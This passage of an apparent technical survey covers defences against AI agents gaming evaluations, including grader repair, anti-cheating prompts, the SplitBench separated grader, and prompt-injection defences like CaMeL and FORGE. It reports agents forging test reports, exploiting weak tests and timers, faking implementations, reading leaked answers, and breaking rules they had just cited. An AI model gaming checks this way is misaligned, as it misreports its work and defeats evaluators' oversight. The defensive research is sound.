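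*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) therefore moves the grader to a fresh container before repairing it. A program runs the reference solution in a disposable container, notes which files change, and uses this to list the files that may pass to the grading container. The list is broad at first and usually includes the whole working folder. The repair loop can then narrow the list as well as patch the grader.

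GPT-5.6 Luna, a relatively weak model, repaired 102 Terminal-Bench tasks in up to 15 rounds. Stronger models then attacked the tasks unaided, with descriptions of the published attacks, or with access to the grader's code. The table shows how often Claude Opus 5's attempts succeeded, including in an experiment where the loop repaired the graders without moving them.

| Version of the grader | Unaided attacks | Published attacks | Attacks with the code | Honest work |
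|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Repaired in the agent's container | 33.3% | 82.0% | 92.8% | 91.2% |
| Moved to a fresh container | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Moved and repaired | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

Moving the grader stopped most of the published attacks, which repair alone had hardly affected. But the move made almost no difference to an attacker who could read the grader's code, because that attacker can design a submission the tests will accept without altering the grader. Only repair helped against this attacker, and after all 15 rounds of repair, Opus 5 could still defeat 72% of the tasks at least once in three attempts. This matters because many benchmarks publish their graders, and an agent in training gets far more than three attempts.

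The other attackers and benchmarks show a similar pattern. Each cell gives the success rates with the original grader, after the move, and after both the move and the repair, in that order.

| Benchmark and attacker | Unaided attacks | Attacks with the code |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5% → 19.9% → 7.8% | 82.4% → 89.9% → 49.3% |
| Terminal-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% → 19.9% → 8.2% | 83.3% → 78.4% → 40.2% |
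| KernelBench, Claude Opus 5 | 93.1% → 3.1% → 0% | 98.1% → 92.5% → 81.1% |
| KernelBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5% → 0% → 0% | 95.6% → 96.9% → 62.9% |
| KernelBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.9% → 1.3% → 1.9% | 64.2% → 74.2% → 44.0% |
| SETA, Claude Opus 5 | 90.1% → 62.8% → 35.1% | 98.9% → 95.1% → 74.2% |
| SETA, GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.0% → 46.9% → 20.2% | 80.6% → 86.5% → 66.2% |
| SETA, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.2% → 63.2% → 27.5% | 92.9% → 86.7% → 71.8% |

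SETA is a large collection of automatically generated command-line tasks. The move helped less there than on KernelBench, apparently because many of the attacks that Zeng and colleagues inspected exploited shallow checks, which isolation cannot strengthen. For example, agents submitted made-up reports or files that contained only the marker the test looked for.

One Terminal-Bench task, a bug in the astronomy library Astropy, shows how the rounds build on each other. At first, the fresh container received the whole project folder, so tests that came with the submission could replace the real ones. The fixer limited the transfer to the single file that the agent was supposed to change. The next attacks interfered with functions that the tests used to compare numbers, and later ones supplied ready-made answers or ended the tests early. Each led to a repair. Opus 5 then failed in all three attempts,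 although it had the code. It succeeded in all three attempts against a version of the grader that the researchers had repaired only once, after collecting attacks.

On one KernelBench task, by contrast, the hacker gave up after five repairs and the program labelled the grader "robust". Opus 5 still exploited the grader by doing the calculation on the CPU, while the timer measured only the GPU.

To protect honest solutions, Zeng and colleagues accept a patch only after a review, a replay of known solutions and a fresh attempt by a solver. In one task, all eleven known solutions still passed after a repair, but the new solver's program needed a file that was no longer on the list. The patch was rejected, and the fixer put the file back. Without these checks, honest success fell to 71%. Even with them, Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest success on SETA fell from 92.5% to 84.5%. The repairs cost between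 $1.45 and $4.42 per task in recorded model fees.

### Telling agents not to cheat

The easiest protection to add is an instruction in the prompt. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) tested this for the security company Dreadnode in *Every Model Cheats*, using 23 Cybench puzzles and 22 models from seven developers. The agents could search the web. Some runs had no instruction about cheating. Others had an instruction to solve the puzzle legitimately and not to look for the answer online or in the evaluation's own files. The strictest prompt included a list of forbidden actions, a statement that the evaluators were monitoring the run, and a threat of automatic failure.

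A language model, a pattern-matching program and human reviewers checked all 1,518 runs. The analysis leaves out 23 runs in which one model had mostly stopped without acting.

| | No instruction | Plain prohibition | Strictest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an attempt to cheat | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Passes that involved cheating | 78 of 210 | 30 of 204 | 11 of 185 |
| Tasks solved honestly | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |
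| Tasks with cheating through the web | 161 | 76 | 25 |
| Tasks with probing of the evaluation's files | 15 | 29 | 20 |

CAISI had found successful cheating in 0.3% of its logs for the same benchmark. Kouremetis and colleagues partly attribute their higher rate to a broader definition of cheating, which includes failed attempts. But 78 of their 506 runs (15%) passed by cheating, so the definition cannot explain the whole difference.

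The first column needs care because, without an instruction, no rule forbade the agents to search for a solution. Part of the improvement therefore came from telling them the rules. Honest solutions rose even though the total number of passes fell, but this rise is partly due to how solutions were counted, since a model that looks up an answer gets no credit for a puzzle it might have solved unaided.

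The effect of the prompts varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.8 tried to cheat on 65% of the tasks without an instruction and on none under the strictest prompt, while Qwen3 Coder Next stayed at 17% throughout. Eight models still passed at least one task by cheating under the strictest prompt, and in seven cases an agent mentioned the rule and then broke it. Each model attempted each task only once per prompt, so differences of up to four tasks for a single model may be due to chance.

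Web searches fell by 84%, but probing of the evaluation's files did not fall. Seven models that never probed when given no instruction did so under the strictest prompt. Neither searching the web nor probing the files is tampering. The evaluation harness compared the submitted string with the correct one outside the sandbox, so the experiment shows whether instructions deter agents from obtaining answers, but not whether they deter agents from changing a verdict.

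*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) removed the need for a judge. It added an "admin" folder containing the reference solution and the tests to the environments of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, along with a program that records every access to the folder. The prompts became more specific in steps. The table omits one intermediate step, a warning about an unnamed information leak.

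| Model | No warning | General warning against hacking | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

These are lower bounds, because the program detects only visits to the planted folder. A general warning roughly halved the rate for most models, and specific prohibitions nearly eliminated the behaviour in all but Gemini. In one run under the most specific prompt, GLM-5.2 ran the files in the folder and then reasoned that the rule forbade only reading them, whereas a reference monitor would have blocked both actions.

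Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the realistic case because evaluators do not usually know where the flaws are. An evaluator who can name a folder that the agent must not read can remove that folder instead of warning about it.

### Comparing instructions, separation and repair

The percentages from these experiments cannot be used to rank the protections because they measure different things. The 8.5% rate in Kouremetis and colleagues' experiment comes from agents that nobody had asked to cheat, while the 12.1% rate in Zeng and colleagues' experiment comes from agents that were ordered to attack.

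Instructions affect only what an agent tries to do, and evaluators have to measure that effect again for every new model. Instructions are most useful where a technical restriction would also prevent legitimate work, such as reading documentation online. A clear rule also makes a violation easier to identify afterwards.

Separation is the best-supported defence against tampering. Zheng and colleagues' calculation from past runs and Zeng and colleagues' experiment with new attacks both support it. Its effect does not depend on the agent cooperating or on anyone having anticipated the attack. However, it does not restrict what the agent can put into a permitted file, which is why attackers with the grader's code did so well after the separation.

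Repair can fix those remaining flaws, including weak tests, but only the ones the hacker discovers. After moving the grader, Zeng and colleagues reduced Opus 5's success with the code from 96% to 77% in the first two rounds. The next thirteen rounds reduced it only to 63%. An evaluator also has to keep checking that honest work passes, because each patch can narrow what the grader accepts.

Separation does not appear to reduce honest success, partly because of how Zeng and colleagues chose their tasks. They started with 241 SETA tasks and kept the 155 that Luna could solve and whose reference solution still worked after the move. The published figures do not show how many of the other 86 failed because their graders needed something that the fresh container lacked.

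## An experiment in separating tests from verdicts: SplitBench

Zeng and colleagues moved graders into a fresh container, but the agent's code still ran there beside the tests, and the verdict came from that same container. SplitBench, which Houlamy and colleagues presented in November 2026, moves the verdict out of the container where the tests run. The tests produce values, and a separate program, which the agent's code cannot reach, holds the right answers and compares the values with them.

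A few earlier benchmarks did something similar for their own tasks. MirrorCode, for example, asks agents to rebuild a program from its behaviour and compares the outputs outside the containers that run the agent's code. SplitBench is meant for tasks written by other people. It converted two existing benchmarks, checked that honest work still received the same verdicts, and then had a strong model attack the result. It is the most complete published application of privilege separation to grading.

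### What the designers assume about the agent

The attacker in SplitBench's threat model is the agent under test. It may know exactly how its work will be graded, because the grader's code could be in its training data or on a website it can visit. The code it submits runs after the agent has stopped, and may take complete control of the environment where the tests run. Only the hidden data and a random seed have to stay secret. The operator chooses a seed for each run so that an agent cannot predict randomly generated tests.

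Houlamy and colleagues trust the containers to enforce their configured boundaries. They assume that the benchmark's authors wrote sensible tests, but they don't trust the way the benchmark runs them. They also rely on SplitBench's own components, but they include attacks on these in the threat model. If a malformed file could break SplitBench's parser, or an agent could leave its container because SplitBench had given it excessive privileges, that would be a flaw in SplitBench, but an escape through a bug in the Linux kernel or the container software would not be. The threat model also excludes weak tests, answers that are already public, hardware side channels, and misuse of services the agent is allowed to reach.

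The designers set four security goals:

- **Mutual isolation:** the agent's work reaches the grading side through one defined channel, and nothing else passes between them.
- **Verdict integrity:** only the grader decides whether an attempt passes, even if the agent's code controls the environment where the tests run.
- **Test case isolation:** no test case can affect another.
- **Access control:** the agent can reach only the resources that a written policy allows.

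### From "abcdef"[::2] to a verdict

In the ABS task, the modified interpreter has to turn "abcdef"[::2] into "ace". SplitBench grades it in seven steps.

1. The agent edits the interpreter in its own environment. It can try any expressions it likes, but these results do not count.
2. Once that environment has stopped, SplitBench compares the interpreter's folder with the original and lists every changed file, with a fingerprint of its contents. It ignores test files and compiled files, so any changes to the tests stay behind.
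3. SplitBench copies the listed files onto a fresh copy of the original environment and builds the interpreter there.
4. The grader releases a list of expressions, including "abcdef"[::2], to a test environment. The expected answer "ace" stays with the grader.
5. In the test environment, a small program called an adapter runs the new interpreter on each expression and returns whatever comes out, without checking it.
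6. SplitBench checks the form of the returned data. It must be a single value in JSON, a common text format, within a size limit and with only the fields that the task has declared.
7. The grader compares each result with the hidden data. The attempt passes only if every result matches.

The benchmark's original test kept the expressions, the expected answers and the comparison in one file, which ran alongside the agent's code. The conversion separates these three parts. It covers 12 original tests with 109 inputs, grouped into four cases. Each case runs in a new environment, which SplitBench destroys afterwards. The cases share only the interpreter that SplitBench built in the third step, before the submitted code had access to any test expressions.

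For tasks that don't require running anything, such as the chess task, SplitBench skips the third, fourth and fifth steps.

The test environment has no network connection, so submitted code that sees the expressions cannot pass them on. The agent's environment has at most two outside connections. One is a relay that forwards requests to the model's provider and adds the login details itself, so the agent never holds a key that it could use elsewhere. The other is a proxy that allows access only to websites on the task's list.

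SplitBench also fails closed. A case fails if the adapter crashes, runs too long or returns malformed data, or if the returned data makes the grader crash or exceed its memory limit. If infrastructure such as the container software fails, the attempt is invalid, and an invalid attempt never counts as a pass.

### Why a forged report of success has no effect

SplitBench's grader requires a value for each expression, whereas the evaluation harness of SWE-bench Verified looks for the word "passed" in a report. If the agent's interpreter takes over the adapter and returns "all tests passed", SplitBench's grader treats the message as malformed and fails the case.

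The interpreter could instead return invented values in the correct format, but to pass it would still have to supply "ace" for "abcdef"[::2], the reversed string for a step of −1, and an error message for a step of zero. It receives the test expressions only when the case begins, and its environment does not contain the right answers. A program that can work out all of them has, in effect, implemented the feature. The adapter therefore does not have to be trustworthy, because faking correct results is no easier than computing them.

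This argument is weaker when the hidden answers are easier to obtain in another way. If a test expects only an error or a call that never returns, an attacker who has read the task and the grader's code may be able to infer the answer. Another program in the environment may be able to compute the right values. If the benchmark's tests are public, as they are for both converted benchmarks, an agent may have learned the answers in training.

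### Converting 180 tasks

Houlamy and colleagues tried to convert all 202 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE 1.1, and succeeded with 180. They converted 112 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks but only 68 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, which have much more varied requirements.

AI agents did almost all the work. One agent based on Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote the grading of a task, and another reviewed the new version by looking for ways to break it. They repeated this until the reviewer approved. A conversion took a median of just under two hours and would have cost about $10 at Anthropic's public prices. The total was about $3,000, or nearly $17 per task on average, because some conversions cost far more than the median. These figures exclude the agents that coordinated the work, as well as later corrections made when the researchers changed their rules.

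The reviewer found problems in 173 of the 180 conversions, including at least one security problem in 67 of them. In one conversion, the grader reserved memory based on a number reported by the submission. A submission that reported a huge number could have exhausted the memory of the machine on the trusted side, so every grader now runs under a memory limit.

The researchers then tested each conversion by running four kinds of submission through both the SplitBench grader and the native one. The benchmark's own solution had to pass both graders, and an unchanged environment had to fail both. Plausible but wrong solutions had to receive the same verdict from both. Attempts to tamper with the grading had to fail in SplitBench.

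The native graders accepted 230 of these 429 prepared attacks (54%), and SplitBench accepted none. SplitBench's result is weak evidence of its security, because a conversion that accepted one of its attacks would not have been admitted. The native graders' result is more informative, since it shows how easily an attacker who had studied a task could tamper with its grading. In one attack that a native grader accepted, the agent deleted a vulnerable file it was supposed to fix.

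### Agreement on honest work

A secure grader is of little use if it rejects good work, as Zhong and colleagues' repaired KernelBench graders did at first. To test whether SplitBench did the same, the researchers had two ordinary agents, based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT 6.1 Sol, attempt the converted tasks twice under SplitBench and twice under the native graders. They then graded a copy of each attempt's final files with the other grader.

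The two graders agreed on 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons, or 98.7%. Of the 18 disagreements, five were errors by the native grader, which counted tests as passed after they had crashed. Another twelve arose because agents had edited existing tests to match their solutions or written new ones that failed to compile. SplitBench used the original tests, while the native grader ran the test files as the agent had left them. The last disagreement involved a program whose result depended on timing.

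The comparison leaves out some cases that would have been less favourable. Two conversions wrongly rejected submissions that contained symbolic links (files that point to other files). This removed seven comparisons, and counting them as disagreements would lower the agreement to 98.2%. The researchers also left out five tasks because their native tests check something that a copy of the files does not contain, such as a running server. Another 19 comparisons are missing for other reasons, including tests that hung under both graders.

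Agents also passed about as many tasks when they worked under SplitBench from the start as when they ran natively. Sonnet passed 118 and 125 tasks in its two rounds under SplitBench, compared with 121 and 120 natively. GPT passed 140 and 134, compared with 142 both times. The median attempt took five seconds longer under SplitBench for Sonnet and one second longer for GPT.

These agents were trying to solve the tasks, so their results provide almost no evidence about security. They do show that moving the verdict out of the test environment need not make a grader noticeably stricter, at least for the tasks that could be converted.

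### An attacker with the grader's code

For the main security test, Houlamy and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 to obtain a pass without solving the task. It attempted each of the 180 tasks twice, once with a description of SplitBench's design (limited knowledge) and once with the adapter and the grader's code as well (full knowledge). It never received the hidden data.

| | Limited knowledge | Full knowledge |
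|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 180 | 180 |
| Stopped by the model's safeguards | 41 | 12 |
| Completed | 139 | 168 |
| Rejected by SplitBench | 117 | 126 |
| Passed through a flaw in SplitBench | 0 | 0 |
| Passed through an error in the conversion | 1 | 1 |
| Passed through a weak test | 14 | 33 |
| Passed with a faked implementation | 0 | 3 |
| Passed with answers that were already public | 7 | 5 |

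The model's safeguards stopped 53 of the 360 attempts, and 64 of the 307 completed attempts (21%) passed. Weak tests accounted for 47 of the passes, and none came from a flaw in SplitBench itself. The native graders also accepted 40 of those 47 submissions and rejected the other seven for reasons unrelated to the attack.

Weak tests affected 34 tasks, 29 of them from Terminal-Bench. That is 43% of the Terminal-Bench tasks the researchers had converted, compared with 4% for DeepSWE. In one task, the agent had to count the tokens (short pieces of text) in a dataset, but the test checked only that the right number appeared somewhere in the answer file, so an attacker passed by writing every number below ten million. In another, the agent had to reproduce a picture, and the similarity test accepted a single-pixel image.

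Some of these cases are hard to classify as either weak tests or tampering. In one task, the attacker had to prove a theorem, and one passing attempt switched off a safety check in the proof software. This resembles the Lean case from Terminal-Bench 3, where a submission changed the tool that the grader relied on. In another task, the tests called a server through software that the agent had supplied, and a fake version of that software answered the calls with no server behind it. Houlamy and colleagues count both as weak tests because the original benchmark has the same weakness. Under a definition based on effect, both submissions forged the evidence. SplitBench's result of zero therefore applies only to its own mechanisms and does not mean that no tampering succeeded.

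The three faked implementations all came from attackers with full knowledge. The adapter has to load the agent's code to run it, so this code can take over the adapter from inside. The grader receives the returned values but no record of how the submission produced them. One submission was supposed to add statistical functions to a software library but passed the calls to another library that already had those functions. A second left a vulnerability in place but reported that it had refused the dangerous inputs. A third kept the tests from running and wrote the expected results itself, which could be inferred from the task and the grader's code.

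Both conversion errors were simple. One conversion did not grade the server that the agent was supposed to set up. In the other, a comment in the grader's code contained the right answer, and the attacker read it.

The researchers told the attackers not to try to escape the container; attack the relay, the proxy or the underlying machine; send data to outside services; or gain extra privileges. Without these instructions, the model's safeguards would have stopped the attacks. Houlamy and colleagues argue that extra privileges inside the test environment would not have helped the attacker, since SplitBench already treats that environment as hostile. They themselves reviewed the code of the relay, the proxy and the container settings, which is weaker evidence than an attack by someone else.

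The sample is also small. If the 307 completed attempts had been independent tries by a single attacker, zero successes would rule out only success rates above about 1%. An agent in training might get many thousands of tries, and each success would make the next more likely.

A smaller campaign allows a rough comparison with the native graders. The same model made 360 attempts at the original tasks, but its safeguards intervened in 264 of them. Of the 96 that finished, 71 passed without solving the task. SplitBench graded the files from those 71 attempts and rejected 55. The 16 it accepted had relied on weak tests or public answers. The comparison is biased in SplitBench's favour because the model had designed these submissions to fool the native graders.

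### What the separation costs

SplitBench excludes 14 tasks by design, all from Terminal-Bench, where they make up 16% of the tasks. Five need special privileges or changes to system folders. Three produce a running program, such as a server, which cannot be copied as files. Two require the agent's work to be in places that SplitBench cannot collect it from. Four set a speed target, and a time measured in an environment that the submission controls is unreliable.

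The other eight exclusions have less to do with the design. Four tasks were too large, one needed a bigger machine, two came with solutions that failed the tasks' own tests, and the converting model's safeguards stopped work on one.

The tasks that remain are also somewhat more restricted. Web search through the model's provider is off by default, because its traffic does not pass through the proxy. SplitBench does not keep software that an agent has installed outside the task's folders, and it discards file ownership and most permission settings. Tests cannot use the network. For now, evaluators cannot use SplitBench to learn how an agent would manage a live system.

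Most DeepSWE tasks include regression tests, sometimes thousands, which check that a change has not broken anything that worked before. Converting each of them would have taken a lot of work, so as a further concession, the grader in 87 of the 112 DeepSWE conversions accepts the pass or fail that the original test program reports. A submission can forge those reports. Forging them is not enough to pass, because the tests of the new feature still compare values, but an agent that adds the feature and breaks something else could hide the damage.

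### SplitBench and the three requirements

SplitBench comes close to complete mediation by reducing the number of things that need checking. It removes the answers and the verdict from the test environment, then checks only the files that go in and the values that come out. It does not monitor what the submitted code does inside the environment, which would require understanding every file access and every process. Mediation remains incomplete for the regression reports, which can be forged, and for the network, where the proxy can identify which site an agent contacts but not what it does there.

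The design is tamperproof only if the containers keep the agent and its code isolated. If they do, neither can alter the grader, the hidden data or the verdict. But containers share the host machine's kernel, so an agent with a working attack on the kernel would defeat every boundary at once. The designers chose Docker, a common container system, so that existing benchmarks would run unchanged. They say lightweight virtual machines could replace it without changes to the design. Nobody has tested SplitBench's isolation with a hostile agent, because the instructions ruled that out.

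Verifiability is the weakest of the three, and none of the four security goals corresponds to it. An evaluator can still recompute any verdict later, because SplitBench stores the evidence and the function that decides the verdict is deterministic. One person can read the grader for the ABS task, which has 259 lines of Python, in an afternoon. But each of the 180 tasks has its own grader, written by a language model. The trusted computing base also includes the relay, the proxy, Docker and the Linux kernel, which is far too large for anyone to analyse completely.

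The reviewing agent missed both conversion errors, and Houlamy and colleagues admit that a careful human reader would have caught them. They recommend that anyone who adopts SplitBench either run a similar attack campaign or have a person check each conversion. For a benchmark with hundreds of tasks, the human checking could easily cost more than the $10 conversion.

### Harbor's separate grader and the Rewardkit Worker

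Both of the converted benchmarks run on Harbor, a shared framework whose developers have also moved toward separation, in smaller steps. In May, *Verify Harbor tasks in a separate sandbox* (Harbor, 2026) announced that task authors could run the grader apart from the agent and list the files to copy across. The drawback is much the same as SplitBench's. The grader can access only the copied files, not running processes, so a task must save anything the grader needs.

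Terminal-Bench adopted this arrangement in version 3.0. The files handed over in its tasks include database snapshots and whole virtual machine images as well as source code, which suggests that some work on live systems can be turned into files. Because the benchmark keeps the files, its developers can regrade old attempts after repairing a grader. Version 3.0 also introduced a new numbering scheme. The developers explained with the release of 4.0 that a change to the middle number means a grader has changed, for example to stop a form of cheating, and that existing attempts need regrading. SplitBench's results for version 2.0 therefore describe graders that Terminal-Bench has since replaced.

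A separate container does not stop submitted code from forging the results of tests that run beside it. The Rewardkit Worker addresses this by running submitted code under an account with few rights. Rewardkit is a set of reusable parts for graders. Harbor's *Motivation & Design* explains that the graders of popular benchmarks were often complicated scripts, and that authors introduced subtle errors by copying code between tasks. Shared parts partly solve the problem of verifiability because people have to check them only once.

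Houlamy and colleagues, whose own system competes with the Worker, describe the following differences.

| | SplitBench | Rewardkit Worker |
|---|---|---|
| Expected answers while submitted code runs | Outside its container | In the same container, behind file permissions |
| Test cases | A new environment for each | One shared container |
| Who applies the separation | The framework, for every task | Each task's author, by choice |
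| If submitted code takes over the container | It finds no answers and cannot set the verdict | It can reach both |

The last row shows the main practical difference. A flaw in the kernel's handling of user accounts would expose the answers under the Worker, while an attacker in SplitBench would also have to escape the container. But the Worker is easier to add to an existing grader, because the grader's author doesn't have to split each test into inputs, an adapter and a comparison. No published experiment has tested the Worker's security or its effect on honest work, so the table compares only designs.

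### Lessons from programming contests

Organisers of programming contests have had to run hostile code for much longer than benchmark developers. *Security of Programming Contest Systems* (Forišek, 2006) proposed designing contest systems with the methods of computer security. *Security of Grading Systems* (Mareš, 2021) surveyed the attacks that had come up since then, including some that had circulated only by word of mouth among contest organisers and system developers.

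Early contest systems used something very close to a reference monitor. It stopped a program at every request to the operating system, checked the request and then let the program continue. This worked for programs that did one thing at a time. But if two threads of a program shared memory, one could change a file name after the monitor had approved it and before the system opened the file, so the program obtained access that nobody had approved. Most contest systems now limit what a request can reach instead of judging each request by its contents, and SplitBench treats the code it tests the same way.

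Since 2010, Olympiad contestants have written functions that run in the same process as the checking code, which creates a different problem. In Mareš's example, the contestant's function has to guess a secret number using at most 20 questions, but the checking code keeps both the number and the question count in memory that the contestant's code can read and change. Organisers gave the checker's internal functions obscure names and had it mark its output with a secret string, but they still discovered some successful cheating.

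Mareš considers attempts to repair this arrangement futile, because two programs in one process have no proper boundary between them. Mareš recommends doing all checking outside the sandbox, after the submitted program has stopped, and connecting the trusted and untrusted parts through a narrow interface. If a task needs an exchange between the two, they can run as separate processes and send each other messages. SplitBench follows the same plan, although its adapter shares a process with the agent's code. This made the three faked implementations possible, but the adapter contains no answers and does not decide the verdict.

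A contestant in a programming contest usually submits one program, which the grader compiles. A coding agent can alter any number of files in its environment, so SplitBench also has to decide which files may cross over. Compilation is a risk in both settings. Mareš warns that a submitted program can effectively read any file the compiler can, and therefore treats compilation as untrusted. SplitBench likewise builds the ABS interpreter away from the answers.

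Contests can also leak information about their secret tests. Many report how much time and memory a program used on each test, and a contestant can write a program that encodes information about the test in these numbers. Mareš estimates that a typical report could carry 13 bits per test in each submission. SplitBench avoids this problem by sending its results only to the operator and telling the agent nothing. A developer who used it for training would have to return at least the score, which could again leak a small amount of information.

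Unlike SplitBench, contest graders routinely enforce time limits, because the operating system, rather than the submitted program, measures the running time. According to Mareš, the random error is usually no more than a few tens of milliseconds. A trusted clock outside the test environment might therefore let SplitBench restore some of the four tasks it excluded for their speed targets. Tasks in which the program and the checker must exchange messages very rapidly are harder. Separate processes can be too slow for them, and shared memory, which is faster, reintroduces the risk that a program will change a value between the check and its use.

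## Capability systems and policy monitors tested on AI agents

SplitBench protects a grader from an agent that is trying to cheat. Most reference monitors for AI agents address a different threat, indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in an email, web page or file. An agent that reads the text while working for a user may follow it. The agent then resembles Hardy's compiler, because it uses the user's authority for someone else's purpose. In an evaluation, nobody has misled the agent, but it may plan the tampering itself and disguise it, so a defence that only keeps hostile text away from the planning model may not help.

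*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that developers should enforce security outside the model, because attackers have repeatedly evaded defences that depend on training a model to resist attacks. The model may also attack the trusted computing base directly, so every interface the model can reach must withstand hostile use.

The paper also analyses eleven real attacks on commercial agents. By its count, complete mediation failed in only three, but information flowed where it should not have in all eleven. An agent may need to read a private file and send messages without being allowed to send that file to a stranger. The systems below therefore check where data came from as well as who is requesting access.

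### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, separates the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to send Bob a message about a meeting, where Bob's email address is somewhere in a chat channel.

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends the message.
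2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. It does not pass the channel's messages back to the privileged model.
3. To extract the address, the interpreter gives the messages to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value in a set format, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter stores this value with tags that record where it came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities.
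5. Before each tool call, a policy function examines the tool, its arguments and their tags, and allows or refuses the call.

A hostile message in the channel cannot add a step to the program. It might still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, but a policy can forbid sending messages to any address that came from an untrusted source.

These tags limit what a program may do with a piece of data but grant no rights, so they are not capabilities in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a system closer to that sense, in which the agent has no lasting credentials and a broker issues a short-lived right for each approved change.

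The example also shows that CaMeL is restrictive, because a policy that rejects every address from the channel would reject Bob's real address too. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as "comparable" to that of an unprotected agent, but later tests found that it performed much worse. Hempel and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in banking, travel and office work. In the benchmark, attackers plant instructions in what the agent reads. Each table cell gives the result without protection, then with CaMeL.

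| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 47.0% → 0.2% | 82.7% → 38.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 28.3% → 0.4% | 87.0% → 40.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.3% → 0.0% | 29.8% → 26.5% |

With the two stronger models, CaMeL stopped almost every attack but cut the number of completed tasks by more than half. These figures come from a competing system's developers, who ran each configuration once with no user present to approve blocked actions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which also presents a competitor, reports a similar pattern. With CaMeL's policy checks on, every attack failed but task success fell sharply, while some attacks succeeded when the checks were off.

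In one of those successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, and the file's contents determined which branch ran. The plan was fixed in advance, as CaMeL requires, but in effect it carried out whatever instructions the untrusted file contained.

CaMeL has other drawbacks. The privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's output before anyone has seen that output, so the developer must document the output format of every tool. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found this documentation necessary for reasonable performance, but describes it as a modest, one-time job. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL much slower than simpler defences, because a task may require several model calls and rewrites of the program after errors.

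CaMeL's interpreter also falls short on verifiability. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that features the interpreter inherits from Python make programs hard to analyse in advance and prevent strong guarantees about information flow. It recommends a simpler language designed for security. Nikolaou and colleagues keep the language but check each plan before it runs. They translate the plan into a finite set of states and use a model checker to test rules such as "never isolate a computer without approval". If a plan fails, the privileged model receives the offending sequence of steps and tries to repair the plan. Because the translation simplifies loops, the check may reject some safe plans.

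A plan fixed in advance works better for the message to Bob than for most coding tasks. In the ABS task, for example, the agent has to read error messages before deciding what to change next. For this reason, Hempel and colleagues did not test CaMeL on AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks. A similar division of labour does suit grading, where SplitBench can fix the test expressions in advance.

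### FORGE: rules about the history of a run

FORGE lets an agent plan as it goes and checks each action against what came before it. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe how it builds a graph of messages, tool calls and results, with a link wherever one event may have influenced another. People write the policy in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases. One rule is

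Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a)

This rule blocks action a if it sends something outside the organisation, has been influenced by untrusted text, and depends on secret data. Further rules pass the untrusted-text and secret-data labels along chains of links of any length. Datalog always reaches a single verdict in finite time, and the monitor typically took less than a millisecond.

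The researchers tested two policies on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The first, taken from the earlier system FIDES, forbids important actions once untrusted text has entered the agent's context. The second checks whether the user asked for the action and where each of its arguments came from. All the agents in the table also had a simple built-in defence that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results.

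| Added protection | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| A language model's list of permitted tools | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| FORGE, rules about the whole context | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| FORGE, rules about individual arguments | 0.9% | 62.5% |

With the more detailed policy, the agent completed nearly twice as many tasks with almost the same security, but it still failed about a quarter of the tasks it could complete without the policy.

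Enforcement can also raise an agent's success rate. On a benchmark of airline customer service, where following the company's rules is part of the job, FORGE raised the average from 74.7% to 81.5%. Agents with and without FORGE had the same rules in their instructions, but FORGE also blocked violations and sent the agent an explanation so that it could try again.

The test closest to grading involved VS Code Copilot Chat, a coding agent. FORGE let the agent publish code only after every recent edit had been scanned and passed by security scanners, and it read the scanner's output instead of relying on the agent's account. In one run, the agent wrote a search function that was vulnerable to a common database attack. Its own tests passed, but FORGE blocked publication. The agent then ran the scanner, which found the flaw, and fixed the code. The scanner serves as the test suite here, so FORGE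 would let through any flaw the scanner missed.

FORGE guarantees that no forbidden action takes place, as long as it intercepts every relevant action and correctly records every relevant event. A developer has to meet both conditions by adding checks to the software that runs the agent. Palumbo and colleagues do not extend this guarantee to channels without such checks, including raw network connections opened by the agent's code. Hempel and colleagues add that FORGE does not mediate the effects of shell commands, which is a serious gap for a coding agent.

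### Tether: running the command first

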